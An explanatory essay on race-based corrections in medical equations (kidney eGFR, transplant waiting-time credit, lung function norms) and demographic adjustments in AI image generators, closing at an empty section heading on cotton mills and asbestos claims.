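# When Demographic Adjustments Should Depend on Context: Lessons from Race Corrections in Medicine for Generative AI

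## What a demographic adjustment is and how its fairness is judged

A demographic adjustment changes a result, or who appears in an output, based on race, sex or another group trait. Medicine has used such adjustments for decades, mostly in equations that run unseen in laboratory software. Developers of generative AI, software that writes text or draws pictures on request, began making similar adjustments in 2022.

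Kidney testing provides a medical example of demographic adjustment. Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, because measuring it directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it in urine. They measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and an equation converts the reading into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For about two decades, laboratories using the standard equations also multiplied the result by a fixed number, the race coefficient, if the record listed the patient as Black. This raised the reported value by 21.2% in one equation and 15.9% in its successor, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Under the later equation, a result of 55 became about 64.

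The other case is image generation. Someone types "firefighter" into DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that widens the range of people shown when a prompt describes a person but leaves out these details, so that the images better reflect the world's population. This is a diversity intervention, an instruction or training step that makes a generator show more demographic groups.

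The kidney equation uses race to adjust its estimate of a quantity that has a true value, even if nobody has measured it. When a model generates a picture of a firefighter, the person's race is part of the output, and there is no true value to compare it with.

### Blind in either direction

A context-blind correction is a fairness rule that its makers apply everywhere, without checking whether the case calls for it. In ACP Hospitalist's *Correcting medicine's use of race* (2021), David Jones of Harvard Medical School uses Barack Obama to show how the kidney coefficient did this. Nearly every American hospital would have raised Obama's estimated kidney function because his chart would list him as Black. Jones argues that if ancestry matters here at all, it matters through variants of the APOL1 gene that are most common in West Africans, and Obama's father came from Kenya, in East Africa.

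A rule that forbids adjustment everywhere also ignores context. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that work on fair machine learning has come to adopt such a rule by counting any difference between groups as unfair. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a language model that gives a different answer for the sake of equality gets the law wrong. Such a model needs difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups where fact, law or a stated value calls for it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the term "formal equality" for the shortcut that may displace this ability, which is to treat everyone the same regardless of the case.

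Deleting race from a model's inputs does not guarantee that the model is blind to race. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), explains that many details, each only slightly related to group membership, can together reveal it, and a learning algorithm will use them if they improve its predictions. When developers have picked a few inputs by hand, deleting race may make the model blind to it, but this can also cause harm. The chapter gives the example of medication that legitimately varies with race because race tracks some underlying cause.

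A conditional adjustment, the alternative to both kinds of blindness, applies only when stated features of the case warrant it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the image generator receives it and adds descriptions of people only if the request left them vague. OpenAI conceded that rewriting can change the meaning of a request. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

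Most of the difficulty in conditional adjustment lies in choosing which features to check. OpenAI's rule depended on whether the user had specified the people, not on whether the historical setting did. A request for German soldiers of 1943 names no race, and Google's generator Gemini became notorious for the racially diverse Nazis it drew.

### Facts, values and open requests

The kind of question the system faces is worth checking. Wang and colleagues sort fairness tests into descriptive tests, which use questions of fact, normative tests, which use questions of value, and correlation tests, which use requests that leave open which of the two is meant.

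Some questions have factual answers, such as who signed a given document or which of two countries had the larger share of Christians in 2010. For these questions, an adjustment is right only if it makes the answer more accurate, whatever the intent behind it. The facts can be subtle. In one legal question that Wang and colleagues wrote, a clothing store bans headwear, and the task is to identify which item the store might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so treating the two alike would misstate the law.

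Who should get extra help is a question of values, which records alone can't settle. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black Americans into a particular occupation. An adjustment in such a case acts on a value. People can ask its makers to state that value, and those who hold other values can object.

The prompt "Draw a doctor" leaves open whether the picture should show the medical profession as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues left such prompts out of their benchmark because they found them too underspecified to have a right answer. An image generator must still draw somebody, so its developer needs a target distribution, which is the mix of groups the generator is meant to produce when the user has not specified one. The target could match the world's population or the doctors in the user's country, or it could give every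 group an equal share, and each choice gives different pictures. OpenAI admitted that its default might not match the makeup of any particular culture or region.

Medical equations tend to mix fact and value. How well a patient's kidneys filter is a fact, but doctors also use the estimate of it to decide who should go on a transplant list, which is partly a question of value. If someone changes the estimate to make the list fairer, every other doctor who reads it gets a slightly wrong measure of kidney function.

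### Three criteria and a worked example

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness for scores that predict outcomes such as illness or loan repayment. *Classification* reduces them to essentially three. In what follows, R is the score, A is the group and Y is the outcome that the score is meant to predict.

Independence requires the score R to have the same distribution in every group A. Separation requires this only among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no test, separation means equal error rates, so the test misses the same share of ill people in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people. Sufficiency requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group.

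In an invented example, a disease affects 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 300 of the 1,000 people in group B. A test flags some of them for treatment. It does fairly well in group A, and its designers can make it stricter or more lenient in group B. The table shows three settings for group B, each of which meets one criterion.

| | Group A | Group B: separation | Group B: sufficiency | Group B: independence |
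|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 340 | 250 | 500 |
| Ill people among them | 450 | 270 | 225 | 285 |
| Ill people missed | 10% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Healthy people flagged | 10% | 10% | 3.6% | 31% |
| Flagged people who are ill | 90% | 79% | 90% | 57% |
| Unflagged people who are ill | 10% | 4.5% | 10% | 3% |

When illness rates differ between two groups, no amount of tuning can give a useful test both equal error rates and equal shares flagged. The share flagged in a group is the detection rate times the proportion who are ill, plus the false alarm rate times the proportion who are healthy. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are ill, the two shares differ by 0.2 × (detection rate − false alarm rate). This difference is zero only if the test flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

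The conflict between independence and sufficiency is even easier to show. Suppose half of each group is flagged, and in both groups the risk of illness is 90% with a flag and 10% without one. Then 50% of each group must be ill, which contradicts group B's actual rate of 30%.

The remaining pair, separation and sufficiency, caused the public quarrel. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, of bias against Black defendants, because its error rates differed by race. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that the first followed from the second. Her equation is

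false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

where p is the proportion of the group with the outcome, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have it. Put in group A's numbers (p = 0.5, PPV = 0.9, miss rate = 0.1) and the false alarm rate is 10%. Keep everything the same but change p to 0.3, and it has to be 4.3%. When the underlying rates differ, a flag that means the same thing in both groups forces some error rate apart.

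Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that take many values. Their conditions are calibration within each group, which is a slightly stronger form of sufficiency, and equal average scores across the groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. A score can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if it comes close to one of those two exceptions. The proof covers any method of scoring, including human judgment, whether or not the score uses race, so removing race from an equation does not avoid the conflict. The theorem does not involve independence; *Classification* separately proves the conflicts that do. Independence is also the only criterion that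 a perfect test would violate when base rates differ, since it would still flag 500 people in group A and 300 in group B.

Someone therefore has to choose between the settings, and the choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they receive treatment, the setting that satisfies sufficiency leaves a quarter of group B's ill people without it. If they undergo a risky operation, the setting that satisfies independence exposes 215 healthy people to it to make the totals equal. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the table supports her view because it shows the harm each option does but not which harm to accept.

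The table also doesn't show why fewer people in group B are ill, or whether doctors merely diagnose them less often. It also requires outcomes, and a drawing of an unspecified doctor has none against which to count errors, so separation and sufficiency can't be applied. We can still judge the mix of people shown, but that requires a target distribution, which is disputed.

### The 2020 list and the timeline

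Medicine's debate over race corrections intensified in 2020. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listed thirteen tools, from cardiology to lung medicine, that changed their output according to a patient's race or ethnicity. Some corrections lowered Black patients' estimated risk. An American Heart Association score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure added three points for anyone who was not Black, and the association gave no reason. The American version of a fracture calculator multiplied a woman's risk by 0.43 if she was Black. Other corrections raised the estimate. A heart surgery calculator put a low-risk white patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation at 0.492%, and changing only the race to Black raised it to 0.586%. Vyas and colleagues feared that both kinds of error could deprive Black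 patients of care, because a cardiologist might think a patient too well to need it and a surgeon might think a patient too ill for an operation.

Their main complaint was that developers ran a regression, found that race correlated with the outcome, and put it in the formula without establishing what it stood for. Race was a proxy, a recorded trait used in place of a cause that nobody had measured. Their most telling example is the calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean. Its developers included race but left out marital status and insurance, which also correlated with success in the underlying study.

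Vyas and colleagues proposed that physicians ask whether robust evidence supports a correction, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities. The first two questions are about facts and the third is about values, so the answers can conflict. The surgeons who built the bypass calculator defended including race because it predicted outcomes, even if they could not explain why. That defense appeals to accuracy and is close to sufficiency. The paper's list of corrections describes what each one may do, but it does not measure harm or refute the surgeons' defense. Vyas and colleagues also wrote, "We do not believe that physicians should ignore race," and they wanted it kept in descriptive statistics, where it can expose injustice.

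Race terms entered common medical equations over several decades. In 1974 two researchers who studied asbestos workers proposed a fixed factor for lung function, and in 2005 the American and European lung societies began to recommend separate norms by race, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). The first widely used kidney equation with a race term appeared in 1999, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. A Boston hospital dropped the term in 2017 and a few others followed, but the wider retreat began after the list came out in June 2020. The next month two American kidney organizations set up a task force, which later recommended a 2021 equation without race for every laboratory in the country, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes. Obstetrics also removed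 race by 2021, and the lung societies endorsed a single averaged norm in 2023, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025). While medicine was removing race adjustments, OpenAI was adding demographic adjustments to its image generators. It announced its DALL·E 2 technique on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, and introduced conditional rewriting with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. By April 2024, Baum and Villasenor had complained in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) that such fixes either failed to diversify the pictures or added diversity where it did not belong. In medicine, two societies had still refused as of May 2026 to remove race from their calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures, on the ground that the loss of accuracy would be unfair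 to underserved patients, Adibi and Sadatsafavi report.

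## The kidney function equation: what the race coefficient did and what removing it changed

Since laboratories dropped the race coefficient, researchers have studied the effects on care, from the blood test to the transplant list. The effects were large at some stages and hard to detect at others.

### From creatinine to a filtration rate

Muscles release creatinine into the blood at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys filter it out. If the kidneys slow to half their former speed, creatinine builds up until each milliliter of blood holds about twice as much. At that point the slower filter clears as much per minute as the muscles add. Roughly, then,

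filtration rate = creatinine produced per minute ÷ creatinine per milliliter of blood

A blood test measures the level of creatinine in the blood, but not how much the body makes. A muscular man of 25 makes far more than a frail woman of 80, so a reading that is normal for him may mean that her kidneys are failing. Eating meat also raises the level. An equation therefore has to estimate production from what the laboratory knows about the patient, usually age and sex.

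Developers base these estimates on data from people whose filtration rate they have measured directly. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, developed its 2009 equation on 8,254 people. Researchers tracked the chemical iothalamate in most of them, according to the review *Kidney function estimation equations*.

Race came in because of a pattern in data of this kind. As WHYY's *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function could be hurting* recounts, researchers found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured kidney function. An equation without a correction would have made the Black participants' kidneys look worse than they were, so the researchers added a multiplier. In the 2009 equation it is the last term:

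eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^a × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

S is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The result is in milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square meters. One of the two middle terms always equals 1. For a man with creatinine above 0.9, that is the min term, and doubling his creatinine cuts the estimate by 57%.

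In 2021 the collaboration fitted the equation again to the same data, this time without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^a × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here a is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Every coefficient changed slightly because one curve now had to fit everyone. Some hospitals had already made a cruder change by keeping the 2009 equation but no longer applying the race coefficient of 1.159. The two changes give different results.

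### What was wrong with the muscle explanation

The 1999 equation introduced the race term with the explanation that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons." *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes this line and calls it a misconception without evidence behind it. Black participants did have higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function, and later American data agree, but the claim that muscle caused the difference was a guess.

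Differences in muscle and other influences on creatinine don't seem to fully explain why race matters in equations that estimate kidney function. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes research in which creatinine equations without race systematically misclassified patients, even after the researchers accounted for various influences on creatinine other than kidney function. Muscle may explain part of the difference, but nobody has shown what explains the rest.

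Race was therefore a crude proxy. The coefficient was supposed to represent muscle, but it raised the estimate by the same 15.9% for a weightlifter and for a man wasted by years of illness if both were recorded as Black. A wrong explanation for the multiplier doesn't make it inaccurate, though, because it came from measurements, and removing it doesn't change the difference in creatinine.

### One patient under both equations

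For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, which is far above normal, both equations first divide the creatinine by 0.9 to get 4. The 2009 equation then gives an estimate of 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50, or 18.6, and the race coefficient raises it to 21.5 if his chart lists him as Black. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^50, or 19.7, whatever his race.

The difference matters because a kidney transplant candidate who isn't on dialysis begins to accrue waiting time only when the filtration rate is 20 or lower (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). Waiting time weighs heavily in deciding who gets the next kidney. A hospital could put this man on the list with a rate of 21.5, but he wouldn't begin to accrue waiting time as he would with a rate of 19.7.

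Solving the equations for creatinine shows how much sicker he had to become.

| Man of 50 | 2009, recorded as Black | 2009, any other race | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.56 |

Under the old equation, a Black man needed 13% more creatinine in his blood than a white man of the same age before he began to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant. How long that took depended on how fast his disease progressed. The 2021 equation removed this difference by changing the estimates for both men, so the Black man now starts accruing time earlier than he used to and the white man slightly later.

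### Where the error went

The table above compares the groups with each other but doesn't show which estimate is most accurate. To find out, the collaboration tested its equations on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black, whose filtration rates researchers had measured. The national task force relied mainly on this work when it recommended the 2021 equation, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The figures below are median errors in milliliters per minute, and a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function. One gap appears to be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

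| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race coefficient | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, coefficient struck out | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine, no race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| 2012, cystatin C, no race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the old formula made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were. In this sample, the typical estimate was 3.7 points too high. But removing the race coefficient lowered it by almost 11 points, leaving it 7.1 too low. Only about a third of the boost was excess, so a coefficient about two-thirds the size would have been roughly right for these participants.

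Even the 3.7 figure is uncertain, because the studies did not all measure filtration in the same way. When the collaboration adjusted for this, the 2009 equation's estimates were unbiased for Black participants and too low for everyone else. The difference in bias between the groups did not change. The data are therefore stronger evidence of how the coefficient affected Black patients' estimates relative to others' than of how far either group's estimates were from the true values.

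The 2021 equation typically underestimates kidney function in Black participants by about as much as the old equation overestimated it. It also overestimates kidney function in everyone else by a similar amount, whereas the old equation had almost no error for them. The same reported eGFR now indicates better kidney function in a Black patient than in a white one, so the new equation violates sufficiency more than the old one did.

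How the error is divided between Black participants and everyone else depends on the makeup of the development data, which were 31.5% Black. The collaboration tried other proportions, from no Black participants to all Black participants. As the proportion rose, the equation's estimates moved closer to Black participants' true values and further from everyone else's, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. Changing the mix of participants therefore can't eliminate the error from a single creatinine equation.

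The change looks better on another measure that clinicians often use, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. That share rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others, leaving the two groups almost equal. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding large errors could reasonably prefer the 2021 equation, despite its slightly lower accuracy for non-Black patients, but someone who cares about systematic over- or underestimation would not.

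European laboratories instead keep the 2009 equation and don't report a separate value for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. The review attributes this to Black people making up a smaller share of the population there, and notes that the 2009 equation is the more accurate one for patients who are not Black. If the American results carry over, the policy gives most Europeans the best creatinine estimate available but gives Black Europeans the worst one in the table.

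### Diagnosis, drug doses and donors

An eGFR below 60 for more than three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The collaboration used a national health survey from around 2000 to project how its new equation would change diagnoses among American adults. The share of Black adults with the disease would rise from 14.3% to 16.3%, or by about 620,000 people. Among everyone else it would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or by about 3.2 million people. Public argument before 2021 mostly concerned a cruder change, removing the adjustment without refitting the equation, which would reclassify more people. Consumer Reports describes research on more than 56,000 Boston-area patients in which removing the adjustment would have moved a third of the Black patients to a more severe stage.

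A new diagnosis helps if it leads to earlier treatment, but it may also be wrong. Some of those 3.2 million other people may lose a diagnosis they needed.

Drug dosing involves a similar trade-off. The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or withhold the drug when kidney function is low. An estimate that is too low can keep a useful drug from a Black patient who could have tolerated it, while an estimate that is too high can expose a white patient to a toxic dose. Pharmacists have long set doses with a separate formula, the Cockcroft-Gault equation. In June 2026 a coalition of pharmacy organizations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) urged hospitals to replace it with the 2021 equation, adjusted for the patient's body size. If hospitals switch, the errors in the table will start to affect doses that pharmacists have been setting with Cockcroft-Gault.

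The old coefficient helped Black volunteers qualify as living donors by raising their estimated kidney function. Hospitals look for high function because a donor must be able to live safely with one kidney. Suppose a 40-year-old Black woman with a creatinine of 0.9 offers a kidney to her brother. The 2009 equation estimates her filtration rate at 93 and the 2021 equation at 83, and Poff's briefing describes anything above 90 as normal at her age. A careful program would measure her filtration rate directly before turning her away. If it relied on the estimate alone, her brother could lose the transplant because of a change meant to help Black patients get kidneys.

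### Cystatin C

All of these errors come from estimating how much creatinine a person makes. Measuring cystatin C, a protein that cells throughout the body release, avoids much of that problem because its level depends far less on muscle. It too is only a blood marker, so an equation still has to convert its level into an estimate of kidney function. But *Bias and Accuracy* reports that race was not associated with the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, and in the collaboration's test the gap between the groups shrank to 0.8. A better measurement can therefore remove the need to decide whether to keep a race term.

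Cystatin C alone is less precise, though. Its estimates came within 30% of the measured value for 84.6% of Black participants, slightly fewer than with creatinine alone. The equation that uses both markers was the most accurate, with more than 90% of estimates in that range in each group. Its small remaining bias is nearly all overestimation in people who are not Black. The main obstacle to using cystatin C is that few laboratories measured it cheaply and routinely in 2021, while every laboratory measures creatinine that way.

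Although the test with both markers is more accurate, it eliminates most of the extra diagnoses. The projected share of Black adults with kidney disease is 13.9% with both markers, slightly below the 14.3% under the old race-adjusted equation. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) reports a similar finding for transplants by Elaine Ku, a kidney specialist who studied the waiting time patients could accrue before dialysis. Racial differences remained under the equation with both markers but not under the 2021 creatinine equation. Ku suggested that the creatinine equation might do most to reduce these differences, pending confirmation in other groups of patients.

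The less accurate equation may therefore make the waiting list more equal, because it underestimates Black patients' kidney function. UCSF also mentions earlier work by Ku that found that registering Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients might improve equity. That proposal puts the adjustment in the listing rule, where everyone can see and debate it. The 2021 equation has some of the same effect, but it makes the adjustment inside a laboratory result that other doctors use to prescribe drugs.

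### Referrals at Stanford

Stanford Health Care switched to the 2021 equation on December 1, 2021. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) describes what followed among 574,194 adults who had at least one creatinine test between January 2019 and September 2023. As expected, Black patients' estimated kidney function fell, and some moved into more severe stages of kidney disease. Quarterly rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change meaningfully after the switch.

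The most natural reading is that primary care doctors don't refer patients by formula. A slightly lower number on a report is one factor among several, including the patient's other illnesses and insurance, the wait for an appointment and the doctor's habits. The researchers similarly concluded that technical fixes alone will not undo deep inequities. But the study could have missed a small effect on patients near a threshold, because only 5% of the patients, or fewer than 29,000 people, were Black, and presumably most of them had kidneys healthy enough that neither equation would prompt a referral. Hospitals with more Black patients might also see a different result.

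### Credit for lost waiting time

The transplant list uses eGFR as a fixed cutoff, so a candidate can start accruing waiting time at 20 but not at 21. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for American transplants, prohibited race-based eGFR calculations for transplant listing from July 27, 2022. The ban wasn't retroactive, so Black candidates already on the list kept the later start dates that the old equation had given them. Without a further change, the lost waiting time would have counted against them until they got a kidney or died.

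The network's board therefore unanimously approved a second policy that December, and it took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023). Every kidney program had a year to go through its list, find Black candidates whom the coefficient had delayed, and ask the network to backdate their waiting time. Poff reports that the committees behind the policy first planned to make this voluntary because they worried about the workload for large hospitals. Commenters objected that a candidate's credit would then depend on which hospital had listed them, and the committees made it compulsory. The committees also considered giving everyone the same amount of time, but decided against it because the coefficient had delayed some people far longer than others.

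To earn the credit, a candidate needs an old test result that was above 20 with the race term and is 20 or lower without it. A result of 22 that becomes 19 without the race term qualifies, but a 14 that becomes 11 doesn't, because the patient had already met the threshold and something else must have kept them off the list. The rule was a response to some committee members who had pointed out that late referral happens to patients of every race. Candidates already on dialysis can also qualify if they have such a result from before dialysis began.

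The credit is open only to Black candidates. Race is the first criterion in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), and programs don't assess candidates listed as white. Within months of removing race from the equation, the network used race to decide who could regain waiting time.

Using race to award the credit is fairly consistent with removing it from the equation. The equation used race as a stand-in for some unknown influence on creatinine, while the credit uses it to identify patients whose results laboratories had multiplied, which a hospital can check against an old report. Other patients would have little to claim, since removing the coefficient changes nothing for someone who never had it applied. The credit is a fully conditional adjustment, because race alone doesn't entitle a patient to any additional waiting time. Its weak point is patients whose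 race is recorded differently in different places. A laboratory might have applied the coefficient to a patient of mixed ancestry who then appears on the transplant list under another race. Commenters raised this concern about multi-ethnic candidates, and rules that took effect in September 2025 require programs to have a written procedure for confirming race, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025).

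The network also let programs use any race-free calculation to prove a claim. Many old laboratory reports printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everybody else, and a program could submit the second. That result came from the old equation without the race coefficient, which put Black participants' kidney function 7.1 too low. For the man of 50, it reaches 20 at a creatinine of 3.39, while the 2021 equation reaches 20 at 3.56, so his credit may reach back further than the current equation would justify. That is too generous as a measure of his kidney function, but there is a good case for it as a way to allocate places in the queue, because white men his age who joined the list under the old rules and are still on it began accruing waiting time at 3.39.

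### What the credit changed

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the first national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Of the candidates, 21,119 received credit. The median credit was 1.7 years, the middle half got between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and one candidate got 21.2 years.

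The researchers used transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 to look for a break in the trend when the credit began. The rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate among other candidates showed no significant jump and fell at the same pace. Over the 30 months after the policy began, this decline would amount to about 3 transplants per 1,000 listings in both groups, so Black candidates lost part of their gain in absolute terms but kept it relative to other candidates.

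The details are consistent with the credit having caused the jump. Transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, both those on dialysis and those not yet on it. Transplants from living donors didn't change significantly, which makes sense because their recipients don't wait in the queue. The increase was also a single jump, as a one-time credit would be expected to produce. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, describes the policy as repaying a historical debt and says that getting onto the list remains the challenge.

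The change in transplants that the researchers measured came with the waiting-time credit in January 2023. The ban on race-based equations had taken effect about six months earlier, inside the "before" period, so the study shows what giving time back did but can't separate out the effect of the new equation. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, quotes Vanessa Grubbs, a nephrologist who took the result as an answer to colleagues who had said a race-free equation would not reduce disparities, but the study can't settle that question. The best direct evidence on the equation is still Stanford's, which found little effect.

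Because kidneys are scarce, extra transplants for Black candidates could come at other candidates' expense. The data don't rule this out, so an editorial published alongside the study went too far in saying that they debunked the worry. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1, so if the whole gain had come from them, their rate would have dropped by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval for their change runs from −1.8 to 0.7, so complete displacement looks unlikely, but a loss of 1.2 is well within the interval. Khazanchi cautioned, as Oza reports, that other candidates' rate may have held steady because more kidneys became available in those years. In a year with fewer kidneys, the credit could reduce their transplants, and its defenders would have to argue that the Black candidates had been entitled to those places all along.

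Many people who may have lost waiting time did not get it back. *A Single-Center Assessment* followed 274 Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the network had flagged for review, of whom 109 received credit. For another 104, the hospital couldn't find an old laboratory result that qualified. Most of the rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died before anyone reached their file. Those who received credit gained a total of 298 years of waiting time, and 27 of them had a new kidney by July 2024. Other hospitals have reported success rates of 26% and 54%. The differences suggest that a candidate's chance of credit still depends partly on where they are listed, even though the policy became compulsory to prevent that. Some patients have sued over such delays, including a Black veteran whose suit may proceed (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's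 Waitlist Bias Suit*).

Khazanchi worries that the credit leaves some patients out. He told Oza that it favors people with years of regular blood tests and does nothing for "those patients who just get really sick really fast." At Northwestern, candidates with and without the credit did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighborhood poverty, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison included only people already on the waiting list. A patient who first learned of her kidney disease in an emergency room, on the day she started dialysis, has no old test result to recalculate.

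## Lung function norms: one change, different effects by use

In kidney testing, race changed the estimate of how well the organ worked. Lung testing measures every patient the same way, but doctors compare the result with a norm that depends on race. Surgeons, employers and disability programs all rely on that comparison, so changing the norm can help a person in one setting and harm the same person in another.

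### From a breath to a percentage

In a lung function test called spirometry, a person takes the deepest breath they can and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The air that comes out in the first second is the forced expiratory volume (FEV1), and the total is the forced vital capacity (FVC). Narrowed airways slow the air, so a low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests an obstructive disease such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but the volumes are small, the lungs may be stiff or scarred, though there are other possible causes.

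A volume in liters means little on its own, because tall people have bigger lungs and everyone's capacity shrinks with age. A reference equation therefore gives the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and the laboratory reports

percent of predicted = measured value ÷ expected value × 100

Laboratories also report a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations the result is above or below the expected value. Doctors usually call a result abnormal if its z-score is below −1.645, as it is for one healthy person in 20.

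Lung function equations included race because Black people have, on average, 12% to 15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. The usual explanation was that Black people have smaller chests for their standing height. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) tested the related idea that body proportions account for the difference, using the sitting heights of 6,984 people in a national survey. Adding sitting height made the equations slightly more precise but did not explain the racial differences, which left researchers with a poor explanation for a real difference, as with muscle and creatinine.

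The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published its race-specific equations in 2012. *Reference Values for Spirometry in Moroccan Adults* reports that the GLI-2012 sample consisted of 57,395 white people, 3,545 African Americans, 4,992 Northeast Asians and 8,255 Southeast Asians, all healthy nonsmokers. Each group got its own norm, and people outside these groups got an average of the four norms.

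In 2022 the group reanalyzed the same data to produce GLI-Global, a single race-averaged norm. As Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain, it weighted the records so that each of the four groups counted equally, so one African American participant counted as much as 16 white ones. The new norm is higher than the old Black norm and lower than the old white one, so Black patients' scores fall and white patients' scores rise with no change in their lung function.

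### One man, two scores

In an invented case, a Black man has an FEV1 of 2.9 liters and an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.68. The FEV1 norm for his age and height is 3.4 liters if race-specific and 3.77 liters if race-averaged. His FVC is above 80% of predicted under both norms.

| | Race-specific norm | Race-averaged norm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected FEV1 | 3.4 liters | 3.77 liters |
| Percent of predicted | 85% | 77% |
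| COPD grade | 1 (mildest) | 2 |
| Impairment rating for workers | None | Class 1 |
| Firefighting | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Veterans' disability rating | 30% | 30% |

Most of the changes occur because he crosses the 80% line. A ratio below 0.70 indicates COPD under either norm, but the grade depends on percent of predicted, and grade 2 begins below 80%. Most states rate injured workers using the American Medical Association (AMA) guides, in which the lowest class of lung impairment also starts below 80%. The national firefighting standard rules out a candidate who is below 80% and has a ratio under 0.75.

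So the averaged norm gives him a stronger claim to treatment and compensation, but he loses the job because of it. If he is a veteran, though, his disability pay stays the same. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assigns a 30% rating for a ratio between 0.56 and 0.70, and that ratio is one of his measurements divided by another, so changing the norm doesn't affect it.

### Cotton mills and asbestos claims

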